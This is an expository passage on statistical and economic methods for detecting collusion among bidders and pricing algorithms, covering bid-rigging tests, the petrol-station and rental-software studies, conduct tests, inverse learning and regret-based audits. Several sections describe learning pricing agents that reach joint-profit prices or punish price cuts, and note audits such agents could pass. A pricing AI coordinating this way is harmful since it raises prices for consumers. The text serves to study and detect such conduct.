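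Suppose four firms are 10, 20, 40 and 80 miles from a site. If they compete, their bids should tend to rise with distance. If they are a ring, they may let the nearest firm win, so distance still predicts the winner. But the other three can submit any high bids, so distance may not predict their order. An auditor can test whether distance predicts the order of bids among suspected members, and use the other bidders as a comparison group.

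### Are the bids independent?

Bajari and Ye worked out what any set of competitive bids must look like in their model of an auction. One requirement is conditional independence, which means that after controlling for publicly observed costs, the firms' bids are unrelated. They tested it on contracts for seal coating, a treatment that makes roads last longer, in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota between 1994 and 1998. The regression for a large firm was

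$$\frac{b_{it}}{E_t} = \alpha_t + \beta_{0i} + \beta_{1i} d_{it} + \beta_{2i} k_{it} + \beta_{3i} K_{it} + \beta_{4i} D_{it} + \beta_5 s_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $b_{it}$ is firm $i$'s bid for contract $t$, and $E_t$ is an engineer's estimate of the cost. The firm's own characteristics are its distance from the site ($d$), the share of its capacity already in use ($k$) and its previous work in that state ($s$). $K$ is the most free capacity any rival has, and $D$ is the distance of the nearest rival. Both distances are in logarithms. The constant $\alpha_t$ absorbs anything that raises or lowers all the bids on one contract. The residual $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the bid that the regression can't explain, and the null hypothesis for each pair of firms is that their residuals are uncorrelated:

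$$H_0:\ \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_{it}, \varepsilon_{jt}) = 0$$

Of the 23 pairs that had bid against each other at least four times, four failed the test at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one failure in 23 tests. Only one of the four pairs, firms 2 and 4, had met often (67 times), and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52. Bajari and Ye point out that phantom bidding could cause a negative correlation, since one member of a ring has to bid high when the other bids low.

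However, the regression also pushes these correlations below zero. The constant for each contract makes the residuals on that contract add up to zero, so if one firm's residual is high, the others' must be low on average. With three independent and equally variable bidders, this alone gives every pair a correlation of −0.5. The contracts in the sample had just over three bidders on average, and all four failing pairs had negative correlations, so a correlation of −0.52 is weaker evidence than the test implies.

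### A false alarm

A cost that the auditor can't see may also make competitors fail the test. Bajari and Ye give the example of two firms that always use the same subcontractor's quote when a third firm does not. In the invented figures below, which are in thousands of dollars, firms A and B compete but buy materials from the same supplier, whose quote varies from job to job. The auditor doesn't know about the supplier and leaves the contract constants out of the regression.

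| Contract | A's residual | B's residual | Supplier's quote, relative to average | A's residual after subtracting the quote | B's residual after subtracting the quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +5 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | +3 | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −5 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −5 | −3 | −4 | −1 | +1 |

The residuals the auditor sees have a correlation of 0.94. Four contracts are too few for a significant result, but eight with the same pattern would give a test statistic of 3.9, above the 1.96 cutoff for failing the test at the 5 percent level. Once the auditor includes the supplier's quote, the correlation is exactly zero. Contract constants would remove a cost that all bidders shared, but they can't fully remove one that only A and B share.

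Bajari and Ye had this problem in their first regressions, which left out previous work in the state. Many pairs failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately suggested that familiarity with state regulations was missing. The contractors could not suggest a missing variable to explain the results for the pairs that remained suspicious.

### Does it matter who the rival is?

The second test is for exchangeability. Competitive bidders should care about their rivals' costs and not about who the rivals are. If firm B is 20 miles from a site and firm C is 60 miles away, firm A's bid should stay the same when B and C swap places. A might bid less aggressively when B is the nearby rival than when C is, which could mean that A and B are in a ring. With distance as the only cost, the regression is

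$$b_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_i d_{it} + \sum_{j \ne i} \eta_{ij} d_{jt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

and the null hypothesis is that every firm responds to its own distance in the same way, and to every rival's distance in the same way:

$$H_0:\ \beta_i = \beta_j, \qquad \eta_{ij} = \eta_{ik}, \qquad \eta_{is} = \eta_{js}$$

The seal-coating data were too sparse to estimate a separate response to every rival. Bajari and Ye instead used the longer regression and tested whether each pair of firms had the same four coefficients, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$. Only firms 2 and 5 failed the test, with a p-value of 0.004. In 23 tests, the smallest p-value will be this low almost 10 percent of the time by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. But authorities had punished the owners of both firms for rigging bids in the 1980s, which was an independent reason to suspect them.

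Bajari and Ye treated the suspicious pairs only as candidates. They then tested conduct by working out what markups each explanation implied. Two industry experts found the competitive markups much more plausible than those implied by a cartel, and the final probability of competition was close to 1.

Passing these tests does not rule out coordination either. If every bidder calculates its competitive bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount, all the bids are 10 percent too high but still independent and exchangeable. Pricing agents that respond normally to costs but have all learned to add the same extra markup would pass for the same reason.

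*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test for collusion when the auditor can't see firms' costs. Bidding rings often take turns winning or let the firm that held the last contract keep it, but a firm might also keep winning because its costs are lower. The paper therefore compares firms that narrowly won an auction with firms that narrowly lost. Among competitors, luck largely decides who wins a near tie, so narrow winners should be no more likely than narrow losers to have held the previous contract. If they are much more or less likely to have held it, costs are unlikely to be the reason.

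### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred from the stations' behaviour which of them had adopted such software. As co-authors Clark and Ershov explain, the team tracked how often each station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to changes in oil prices and the weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the changes came within four weeks of each other. Most of these changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to advertise the software widely in Germany.

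Adopters might have had higher margins for other reasons, such as better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at headquarters, which should not depend on the circumstances of one station. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used only three markers, and some estimates changed considerably between the versions:

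| | 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average effect on margins | +9% | about +15% |
| Stations with no local competitor | no significant change | no increase |
| Small markets where only some stations adopted | no change | no increase |
| Small markets where all stations adopted | +38% | almost +40% |

The last two rows cover markets with two stations in the draft and two or three in the final version. The comparison with local monopolies is useful because software can also raise margins by predicting demand or wholesale costs better. Stations without competitors should benefit from that too, but their margins did not rise. The increase therefore seems to depend on how competing stations affect each other.

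This still doesn't show that the programs were punishing price cuts. Programs that adjust their prices at the same times can misjudge demand in the way that leads to collusion by mistake. Such mistakes could also raise margins only where all stations had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues mention these correlated mistakes as an alternative explanation for high algorithmic prices.

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues interpret this as the time the programs needed to learn tacitly collusive strategies. The delay counts against a simple rule with a high markup built in, which would have raised margins at once. But a slowly growing misjudgement of demand or vendors' changes to the software could also explain the delay.

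The stations' responses to each other are more informative. After both stations in a market adopted, they became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if it knows that its rival will follow at once.

The method may have produced part of this result, because it counted a faster response to competitors as one sign that a station had adopted the software. That would not explain why only the response to price cuts changed. But competing stations also cut their prices when a rival does, and Clark and Ershov call the pattern only "somewhat analogous" to trigger punishment or price matching. They also note that nobody outside the firms can see whether neighbouring stations use the same program, and suggest that authorities conduct a census of the software.

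### From dependence to coordination

Petrol stations can see each other's prices, unlike bidders in a sealed auction. In such markets, prices can depend on one another even after an auditor controls for every cost and demand shock. In the standard market, two firms that keep choosing their best response follow each other down from 1.81 to the competitive price. A regression on the rival's past price would detect this dependence even though the firms are undercutting each other. Dependence that remains after good controls therefore shows that at least one agent responds to the other, or that the auditor has missed a common cause.

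To treat an agent's response to a rival's price cut as evidence of coordination, an auditor needs to know whether the response makes the cut unprofitable and whether it goes beyond what the agent would do for its own immediate profit. The clearest cases come from price changes with no market cause, such as a typing error. Suppose two firms both charge 1.81, and an error sets one firm's price at 1.62 for one period. If the other firm's agent only follows costs, it will stay at 1.81. If it seeks only immediate profit and expects the rival to stay at 1.62, it will cut to about 1.54.

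Now suppose the firm has corrected its error and is back at 1.81, but its rival charges 1.47. The rival earns 0.341 in that period but could have earned 0.368 by charging 1.62, so it is giving up profit. The firm that made the error earns 0.151 instead of the usual 0.328, so it loses more than four times what it gained from the accidental cut. If the rival responds this way repeatedly, and only after such cuts, common costs and a shared model are no longer plausible explanations.

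## Can records show whose profit an agent is maximising?

Even without a revealing price cut, an auditor can ask which objective would explain each agent's prices. A price that is too high to maximise a firm's own profit may be optimal if the firm also values its rivals' profits. Economists call the model of behaviour behind a set of prices the firms' conduct. The usual candidates are own-profit and joint-profit maximisation.

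Joint-profit conduct means only that prices match the level that joint profit maximisation would produce. The Q-learning agents in the standard market each pursued their own long-run profit, yet their prices ended up close to what a single owner would charge.

### The conduct parameter

When an industry sells one more unit, the price falls on all the units it was already selling. Firms differ in how much of this loss they take into account, and the conduct parameter $\theta$ measures the share:

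$$P = MC + \theta\, Q \left|\frac{dP}{dQ}\right|$$

$P$ is the price, $MC$ is marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), $Q$ is the industry's output and $|dP/dQ|$ is the fall in price when output rises by one unit. That fall reduces revenue on the industry's existing output, and $\theta$ is the share of this loss that each firm takes into account. It is 1 for a cartel, 0 for firms that take the price as given, and 0.5 for two equal firms that choose their quantities independently, because each counts only the loss on its own half of the output.

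Suppose demand is $P = 100 - Q$ and an auditor observes a price of 55 and a quantity of 45. The equation becomes $55 = MC + 45\theta$. A cartel with a marginal cost of 10 would produce this result, but so would two independent firms that each have a marginal cost of 32.5. An auditor who knew marginal cost could solve for $\theta$, but firms' accounts rarely show it.

Watching demand rise and fall may not help. If demand increases to $P = 120 - Q$, the cartel sells 55 units at a price of 65. Two independent firms do exactly the same if each one's marginal cost is 10 plus the number of units it makes. In *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (1982), Bresnahan showed that the auditor needs a change in the slope of demand. Suppose customers lose a substitute and become less sensitive to price, so that demand rotates around the observed point to $P = 145 - 2Q$:

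| Price under each demand curve | $100-Q$ | $120-Q$ | $145-2Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel, marginal cost 10 | 55 | 65 | 77.50 |
| Two independent firms, marginal cost 10 + own output | 55 | 65 | 67.86 |
| Price-taking firms, marginal cost 10 + industry output | 55 | 65 | 55 |

The price-taking firms have no reason to change their price, because customers would still buy 45 units at 55. The cartel has the most to gain from customers who are less sensitive to price, so it raises its price furthest.

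### When a cartel looks competitive

Corts objected to this method in *Conduct Parameters and the Measurement of Market Power* (1999). The estimate of $\theta$ depends on how the gap between price and cost changes when demand changes, but market power is measured by the size of the gap. If firms don't behave as the equation assumes, how the gap changes can be a poor guide to its size.

A cartel with a cost of 10 might agree on a price of 55 and keep to it under all three demand curves. Because the price never responds to demand, the equation fits perfectly with $\theta = 0$ and a marginal cost of 55. The auditor would conclude that the market is perfectly competitive, although customers pay five and a half times the cost. A pricing agent that always charges 1.81 would also appear perfectly competitive.

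Cartels that rely on threats cause a similar problem. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is temporarily high, so the members may have to accept smaller margins at those times. If they do, their margins respond weakly to demand, or even fall as it rises, and the estimated $\theta$ is too low.

### Testing named models against each other

Many economists now avoid estimating $\theta$ and compare specific models of conduct. They first estimate demand. For each model, they calculate the markup the firms would choose and subtract it from the observed price, which leaves the marginal cost that the model implies. They then need an instrument, meaning something that changes markups but has no effect on costs. The arrival of a similar product nearby is one example. If a model is right, the costs it implies should be unrelated to the instrument:

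$$E[\omega \mid z] = 0$$

Here $z$ stands for the instruments and $\omega$ is the part of the implied cost that the product's observed features don't explain.

Suppose the auditor in the example sees the price rise from 55 to 77.50 when customers lose the substitute. The cartel model implies a marginal cost of 10 before and after the change. The model with two independent firms implies that marginal cost rose from 32.50 to 43.75, even though output fell. If losing the substitute could not have affected the firms' costs, this implied rise is evidence against independent firms.

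With real data, neither model fits exactly. The test measures how badly each model violates the condition, then divides the difference between the two violations by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 favours one model at the 5 percent level. The test can work even if both models are somewhat wrong, so the model it favours may still describe the market poorly.

### Rental-pricing software

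*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applied this kind of test to American apartments. Many landlords use software that recommends rents, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations. The two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. RealPage has not published how its software calculates rents. It might use the demand for each client's building separately, or the demand for all its clients' buildings together. The second would lead to higher rents.

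The researchers had yearly rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out who had adopted which product, and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

They began with two simpler comparisons. In 2009, during the recession, buildings with the software charged about 4 percent less than similar buildings without it. By 2015 they charged nearly 3 percent more. The discount suggests the software helps landlords respond to falling demand, since joint-profit pricing would not lower rents. If so, occupancy in those buildings should also have been higher, but in the researchers' preferred estimate the 2009 difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The 2015 premium could come from a faster response to rising demand or from joint-profit pricing.

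The second comparison was between neighbourhoods. When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood was ten percentage points higher, its users' rents were about 0.4 percent higher and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the differences were 0.7 percent and 0.6 percentage points. A faster response to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so it can't by itself explain this pattern. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it, so Calder-Wang and Kim then ran a conduct test.

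They ran it on ten cities. Their demand model is a more detailed version of the logit formula in the standard market, with renters who differ in income, age and household size. They estimate that the median building loses 3 percent of its renters if it alone raises its rent by 1 percent. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only 1.3 percent. An owner $f$ then maximises

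$$\Pi_f + \tau \sum_{g \neq f} \kappa_{fg}\,\Pi_g$$

where $\Pi_f$ is the owner's profit, and $\kappa_{fg}$ is 1 if owners $f$ and $g$ use the same software and 0 if they don't. With $\tau = 0$, owners care only about their own profit. With $\tau = 1$, they set rents as if all users of the same software shared their profits. The test needs no assumption about how well landlords without software set their rents.

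| Joint profit among | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| RealPage users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of both, after the purchase | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Users of both, before the purchase | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

A positive number favours joint-profit pricing. The first three rows compare it with own-profit pricing, and the last compares it with joint-profit pricing within each product only. The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two tests, but these are also above 1.96. The data therefore favour joint-profit pricing among users of the same product, but do not clearly show it between users of different products. This difference makes some innocent explanations less likely, because a cost shock that hit all large landlords should have affected users of both products.

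The result for the years after the purchase is harder to interpret. The test did not significantly favour full joint-profit pricing, but it did favour weights of up to 0.8 on other users' profits over a weight of zero. RealPage states that it kept the two products separate, so full joint pricing among all its clients would have been surprising.

### How large and how certain is the effect?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit pricing added about \$25 a month to the rent of an apartment in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent in their sample. They put the total for the 4.2 million apartments using the software at \$1.5 billion a year, although their own figures multiply to about \$1.25 billion. Their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference gave a headline figure of \$53 a month. In the paper, that figure is for a hypothetical case in which all of RealPage's clients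 priced fully jointly after the purchase, which the test did not confirm. They also wrote in the slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the demand estimates. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024) used figures from the study's 2024 version, in which the median building lost 4.79 percent of its renters when it raised the rent by 1 percent. By a textbook rule, a firm that maximises its own profit sets its margin, as a share of the rent, at one divided by this number, which gives 21 percent under the 2024 estimate and 33 percent under the 2026 one. For an apartment that rents for \$1,800, the implied marginal cost is about \$1,420 under the 2024 estimate and \$1,200 under the 2026 one. Comparing two models protects the test against some errors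 in the demand estimates, but it doesn't protect the dollar amounts.

Another criticism concerns vacancies. According to an article from the trade publisher PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building has little room for renters who leave a more expensive rival. Landlords would then gain little by coordinating, which could explain why the estimated effect is small. The article's second point is that a landlord may leave an apartment empty in the hope of renting it for more later. In a model that considers one year at a time, the value of waiting could look like a markup. Calder-Wang and Kim deal with part of this problem by letting marginal cost rise steeply as a building fills up, and they advise against using their test in markets where the timing of sales is central.

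The most important limitation for an audit is that the test can't show why rents were at the joint-profit level. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possible causes, including learned collusion, instructions in the code, and faulty demand estimates that could produce collusion by mistake. Errors in those estimates could be larger where more neighbours used the same product, so they could look like coordination in both the neighbourhood comparison and the conduct test.

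### Many goals explain the same price

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a decision rule that earns as much of it as possible. The inverse problem, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, starts with the rule $\pi$ and looks for a reward function $R$ that would make it optimal:

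$$E\left[\sum_t \delta^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right] \;\ge\; E\left[\sum_t \delta^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi'\right] \quad \text{for every other rule } \pi'$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation in period $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\delta$ is the discount factor. There are always many solutions, since a reward of zero for everything makes every rule optimal, and multiplying any solution by ten gives another. Algorithms therefore need a further criterion, such as choosing the reward that makes the observed rule better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They can also restrict the form of the reward.

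Restricting the form doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose both firms in the standard market charge 1.81 in every period, and an auditor assumes that each maximises its current profit plus $\lambda$ times its rival's. All three of these combinations make 1.81 the best choice for each firm:

| Unit cost | Weight on the rival's profit ($\lambda$) |
|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.49 | 1 |

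This is the same confusion between cost and conduct as in the cartel example. An auditor who knows that the true cost is 1 would conclude that each firm gives its rival's profit a weight of 0.71. That conclusion could also be wrong, because the made-up agents that enforced a price of 1.81 could each be maximising only their own profit over time. A patient, selfish agent can leave the same record as an agent that thinks one period ahead and has a stake in its rival.

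### What assuming equilibrium adds

Inverse game theory considers all the agents at once. It assumes that the observed play is an equilibrium, so that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, and looks for payoffs that would make this true. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, write the search as a contest between two players:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{y}\;\sum_i \Big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}; w) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i}; w)\Big]$$

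Here $x_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $x_{-i}$ is what the others did and $u_i$ is the agent's payoff, which depends on unknown parameters $w$ such as costs. One player seeks the change $y_i$ that would have earned each agent the most, holding the others' behaviour fixed. The bracket is the agent's regret, which can also be used alone to test for own-profit behaviour. The other player chooses $w$ to minimise total regret. If total regret reaches zero, the observed play is an equilibrium for those parameters.

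Suppose two firms each charge 1.81, the unknown parameter is their cost, and the search starts at a cost of 1. At that cost, each firm could earn 0.04 more by charging 1.62, so total regret is 0.08. Raising the assumed cost reduces the gain from undercutting, and regret reaches zero at a cost of 1.39. The search would stop there and return two competitive firms with high costs.

The algorithm alternates between small adjustments to $w$ that reduce regret and small adjustments to $y$ that increase it, then averages the values of $w$ it has tried. Goktas and colleagues prove that it gets within $\varepsilon$ of a solution in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ (their formal theorem states $1/\varepsilon$). The proof requires smooth payoffs that are concave in each agent's own action, and regrets that are convex in $w$. For games that continue over many periods, the algorithm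 needs a simulator of the game, and the bound on the number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 1,024. If the researcher has only samples of play, the algorithm has to find the agents' strategies as well as their payoffs, and the guarantee covers only a local solution.

Even a perfect solution may not reveal the true payoffs. Goktas and colleagues point out that recovering them is impossible unless every set of payoffs has its own equilibrium, which is rare.

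An auditor who assumes equilibrium and knows that cost is 1 can rule out that two firms charging 1.81 each maximise only current profit. But learning agents may not be in equilibrium. Some of the agents without memory in Calvano and colleagues' 2023 study charged high prices only because they had stopped exploring too early. An auditor who assumed equilibrium would have to attribute those prices to a higher cost or a stake in the rival's profit, and so would misjudge the agents whose high prices have the most innocent cause.

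Goktas and colleagues tested their approach on simulated markets, where it recovered how much buyers valued goods, and on Spanish electricity prices, which it forecast better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Accurate forecasts don't show that the inferred payoffs are right, since several sets of payoffs can produce the same forecasts. Other researchers have applied inverse learning to order-book data from financial markets.

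### Designing a game to reveal shared profits

An auditor who can choose which games the agents play can learn more than a record would show. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) consider a group of agents, some of which secretly share their earnings. Their basic tool is a game in which agent $j$ can give up 1 so that agent $i$ gains 2. Agent $j$ refuses if it keeps only its own earnings, but accepts if it shares earnings with $i$, because together they gain 1.

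Testing every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 of these games. Xu and colleagues combine many games into one round, so that each agent's choice shows whether it has a partner in a set of candidates. They then halve the set and repeat, for all agents at once. This finds every coalition among $n$ agents in at most $\log_2 n + 2$ rounds, or about 12 for 1,000 agents. A platform that can run only auctions needs about 45 rounds if no coalition has more than three members.

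The proof assumes that agents are rational and that coalition members pool their rewards. The method could expose a bidding ring that divides its winnings, or one program that maximises several clients' combined profit. It would miss tacit collusion, because agents that keep prices high only for fear of punishment keep their own profits and would refuse to give up 1. A language-model agent that was merely generous might give it up and look like a coalition member.

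### Could any costs explain the record?

Revealed-preference tests avoid choosing a particular formula for costs or demand. They ask whether any costs at all, within broad limits, could make the record consistent with a given kind of behaviour. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) developed such a test for firms that choose quantities independently, in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*. In every period $t$, each of these firms satisfies

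$$P_t - c_{it} = q_{it}\left|\frac{dP}{dQ}\right|_t$$

where $c_{it}$ is firm $i$'s marginal cost and $q_{it}$ is its output. All firms face the same slope, so a firm that sells three times as much must have three times the margin. The basic test also assumes that the firms' cost curves stay the same and that marginal cost never falls as a firm produces more. Demand can change in any way. Here is a made-up record that fails:

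| | Price | Firm A sells | Firm B sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 12 | 30 | 90 |
| Week 2 | 7 | 35 | 95 |

In week 1, firm B's margin is at most 12, so firm A's is at most 4 and its marginal cost is at least 8. Firm A produces more in week 2, so its marginal cost is still at least 8. But the price is only 7, and an independent firm would not make its last unit at a loss. For longer records, a computer can check all these conditions at once using a standard method, linear programming. When Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to crude oil producers, it strongly rejected independent quantity-setting.

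A failure shows only that this model of competition, with these limits on costs, doesn't fit, not that there is a cartel. Passing means even less when the firms are alike. If two firms always sell equal amounts, they pass at any positive price, because the auditor can assume that both have the same very low cost and that demand was steep enough to justify the price. Identical pricing agents often sell equal amounts, so a cartel of identical agents could pass easily.

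*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the rental data. Software that pools its clients' data gives each landlord better information, which can change rents even if every landlord still maximises only its own profit. The paper's method finds all the marginal costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords behaved this way, whatever information they had. If all of those costs are implausible, better information can't explain the rents, and the remaining explanation is that landlords punish one another over time.

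Other tests look for joint optimisation directly. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) considers a target tracked by several radars. The target varies its behaviour and observes how each radar responds. The paper defines the radars as coordinating if their responses are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division of their resources would serve one radar better without serving another worse. The test comes from revealed-preference economics, and if the radars pass, the method also reconstructs what each one might be maximising. Passing may not prove much, however, because people who split a budget and each spend their own share as well as possible can also reach a Pareto optimal result without coordinating their spending.

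Only the rental study tested prices that commercial pricing software had recommended, and its data didn't show whether the software learned or what its goal was. Economists designed the conduct parameter and Carvajal and colleagues' test for firms run by people, and none of the studies here tried its method on learning agents that set prices. Such a trial would be easy to run, because researchers who train pricing agents know the agents' costs, demand and goal. The standard Q-learning agents would be a demanding test case because each maximises its own profit, but a single-period conduct test could easily favour the hypothesis that they maximise joint profit, even with their true costs.

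## Can an agent be cleared by showing it could not have earned more alone?

Conduct tests need a model of how firms choose prices, and learning agents may not fit any of the usual ones. An auditor can instead measure only regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing its own prices, given what its rivals charged. Several researchers have proposed clearing pricing agents whose records show low regret.

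### Ordinary and calibrated regret

Ordinary regret, which computer scientists also call external or best-in-hindsight regret, compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{q}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(q)-u_t(p_t)\big], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p)$$

Here $p_t$ is the price the seller posted in period $t$, $q$ is the alternative price and $c$ is the cost of one unit. The quantity $x_t(p)$ is what the seller would have sold in period $t$ at price $p$ if its rivals had charged what they did.

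Suppose two sellers can each post a price of 2 or 3. One buyer arrives each period and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the sales.

| Both sellers post | Unit cost | Each earns | Switching alone would earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An auditor can use regret to catch the sellers that post 3 if the cost is zero, but not if it is 1, because winning every buyer at 2 then earns no more than winning half of them at 3. An auditor who must allow for a cost of 1 therefore has to pass the sellers at 3 as well.

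Calibrated regret, or swap regret, lets the alternative depend on the price the seller posted:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. For example, it might replace 4 with 3 and leave the other prices unchanged. To calculate calibrated regret, the auditor finds the best replacement for each price separately and adds up the gains.

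The difference matters when prices vary. Suppose the sellers can post 1, 2, 3 or 4, their cost is zero, and both repeat the pattern 2, 2, 4:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller earns | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Always posting 2 would earn | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Always posting 3 would earn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Posting 3 instead of 4 would earn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No single price earns more than 4, so both sellers have zero ordinary regret. Their calibrated regret is a third of a unit per period, because each could have undercut the other whenever both posted 4.

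### Why low regret counts as competition

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which each price a seller posts is a best response to what its rivals are likely to charge when it posts that price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, when the cheapest seller wins every buyer, each firm in such an equilibrium earns at most the margin of one step on the price grid. In the example, that limit is 1 per period, while the pattern 2, 2, 4 earns each seller 1.33.

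The standard also allows prices to move together because of a common cause. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang), which sets out an audit based on calibrated regret, argues that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. Hotels in a business district, for example, all expect more guests during the week. A seller can also meet the standard by itself, whatever the other sellers do.

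However, regret does not show whether the agents enforce a high price, because it ignores how a rival would respond to a change in price. The agents in both made-up pairs that charge 1.81 have a regret of 0.04 per period, but only one pair punishes price cuts.

Hartline, Long and Zhang do this deliberately. Another measure, policy regret, compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned under a different rule, once its rivals had reacted. A seller that keeps its price high because it rightly fears a price war can have zero policy regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang regard such outcomes as collusion, so they reject policy regret as a standard for clearing sellers.

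### Inferring what bidders value

The audit builds on a method for studying advertisers. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, wanted to infer how much advertisers valued a click on their search advertisements. Earlier methods assumed that the bids were in equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that each advertiser had low ordinary regret, as many learning algorithms eventually do. If an advertiser values a click at $v$ and has regret of at most $\varepsilon$, then every alternative bid $b'$ must satisfy

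$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ are the extra clicks and extra cost the alternative would have brought.

For example, suppose over 100 searches a higher bid would have brought two more clicks for \$6 more, and a lower bid would have lost three clicks and saved \$6. An advertiser with no regret must value a click at between \$2 and \$3. If the researcher allows \$1 of regret, the range widens to between \$1.67 and \$3.50. Nekipelov and colleagues call the combinations of value and regret that fit the record the rationalizable set.

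*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) notes that this method can't pinpoint a bidder's value the way equilibrium methods can. To get a single number, researchers can choose the value that implies the least regret, an estimate that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also describes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), this approach gave a single value for all but one of 120 bidders. It always favours the explanation in which the bidder did best, which matters a great deal in an audit.

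Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers in Microsoft's search auctions commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their estimated value. A fraction of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret. Regret on the larger remainder was spread well above zero, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that advertisers were still learning. An auditor should therefore expect some regret from bidders who are not coordinating.

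### What the seller must log

A seller's cost plays the same role in a pricing audit as an advertiser's value does in these auctions. The extra difficulty is that the auditor usually doesn't know what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't post. In the 2024 audit, the seller's algorithm must choose its price at random from a list of probabilities, even if it nearly always picks the same one. For every period, the seller logs:

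- the probability of each price,
- the price it actually drew,
- the quantity it sold at that price.

The auditor weights each sale by the inverse of the probability that the seller posted that price. Suppose a seller posts a price of 3 with a probability of 10 percent. Over 10,000 periods it posts that price about 1,000 times, and it makes a sale in 400 of them. Each sale counts as ten, so the auditor estimates that the seller would have made 4,000 sales, or 0.4 per period, had it posted 3 every time. The auditor doesn't need the seller's source code or its rivals' records, but the method works only if every possible price has a positive probability in every period.

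Sellers can adapt an existing algorithm by making it post a completely random price in a small share of periods. If the highest price is 1, this adds at most that share to the seller's regret, provided the algorithm still works when it misses some periods.

The auditor also has to allow for an unknown cost, the difficulty that troubled conduct estimation. The audit requires only a range of possible costs and assumes that the true one stays the same throughout. It then uses the cost that makes the seller look best:

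$$R_* = \min_{c\,\in\,[\underline{c},\,\bar{c}]}\ \max_{\sigma}\ R(\sigma, c)$$

where $R(\sigma,c)$ is the average gain from replacement rule $\sigma$ at cost $c$. This "plausible" regret can never exceed the seller's true regret if the true cost is in the range.

### Passing, failing and the amount of data

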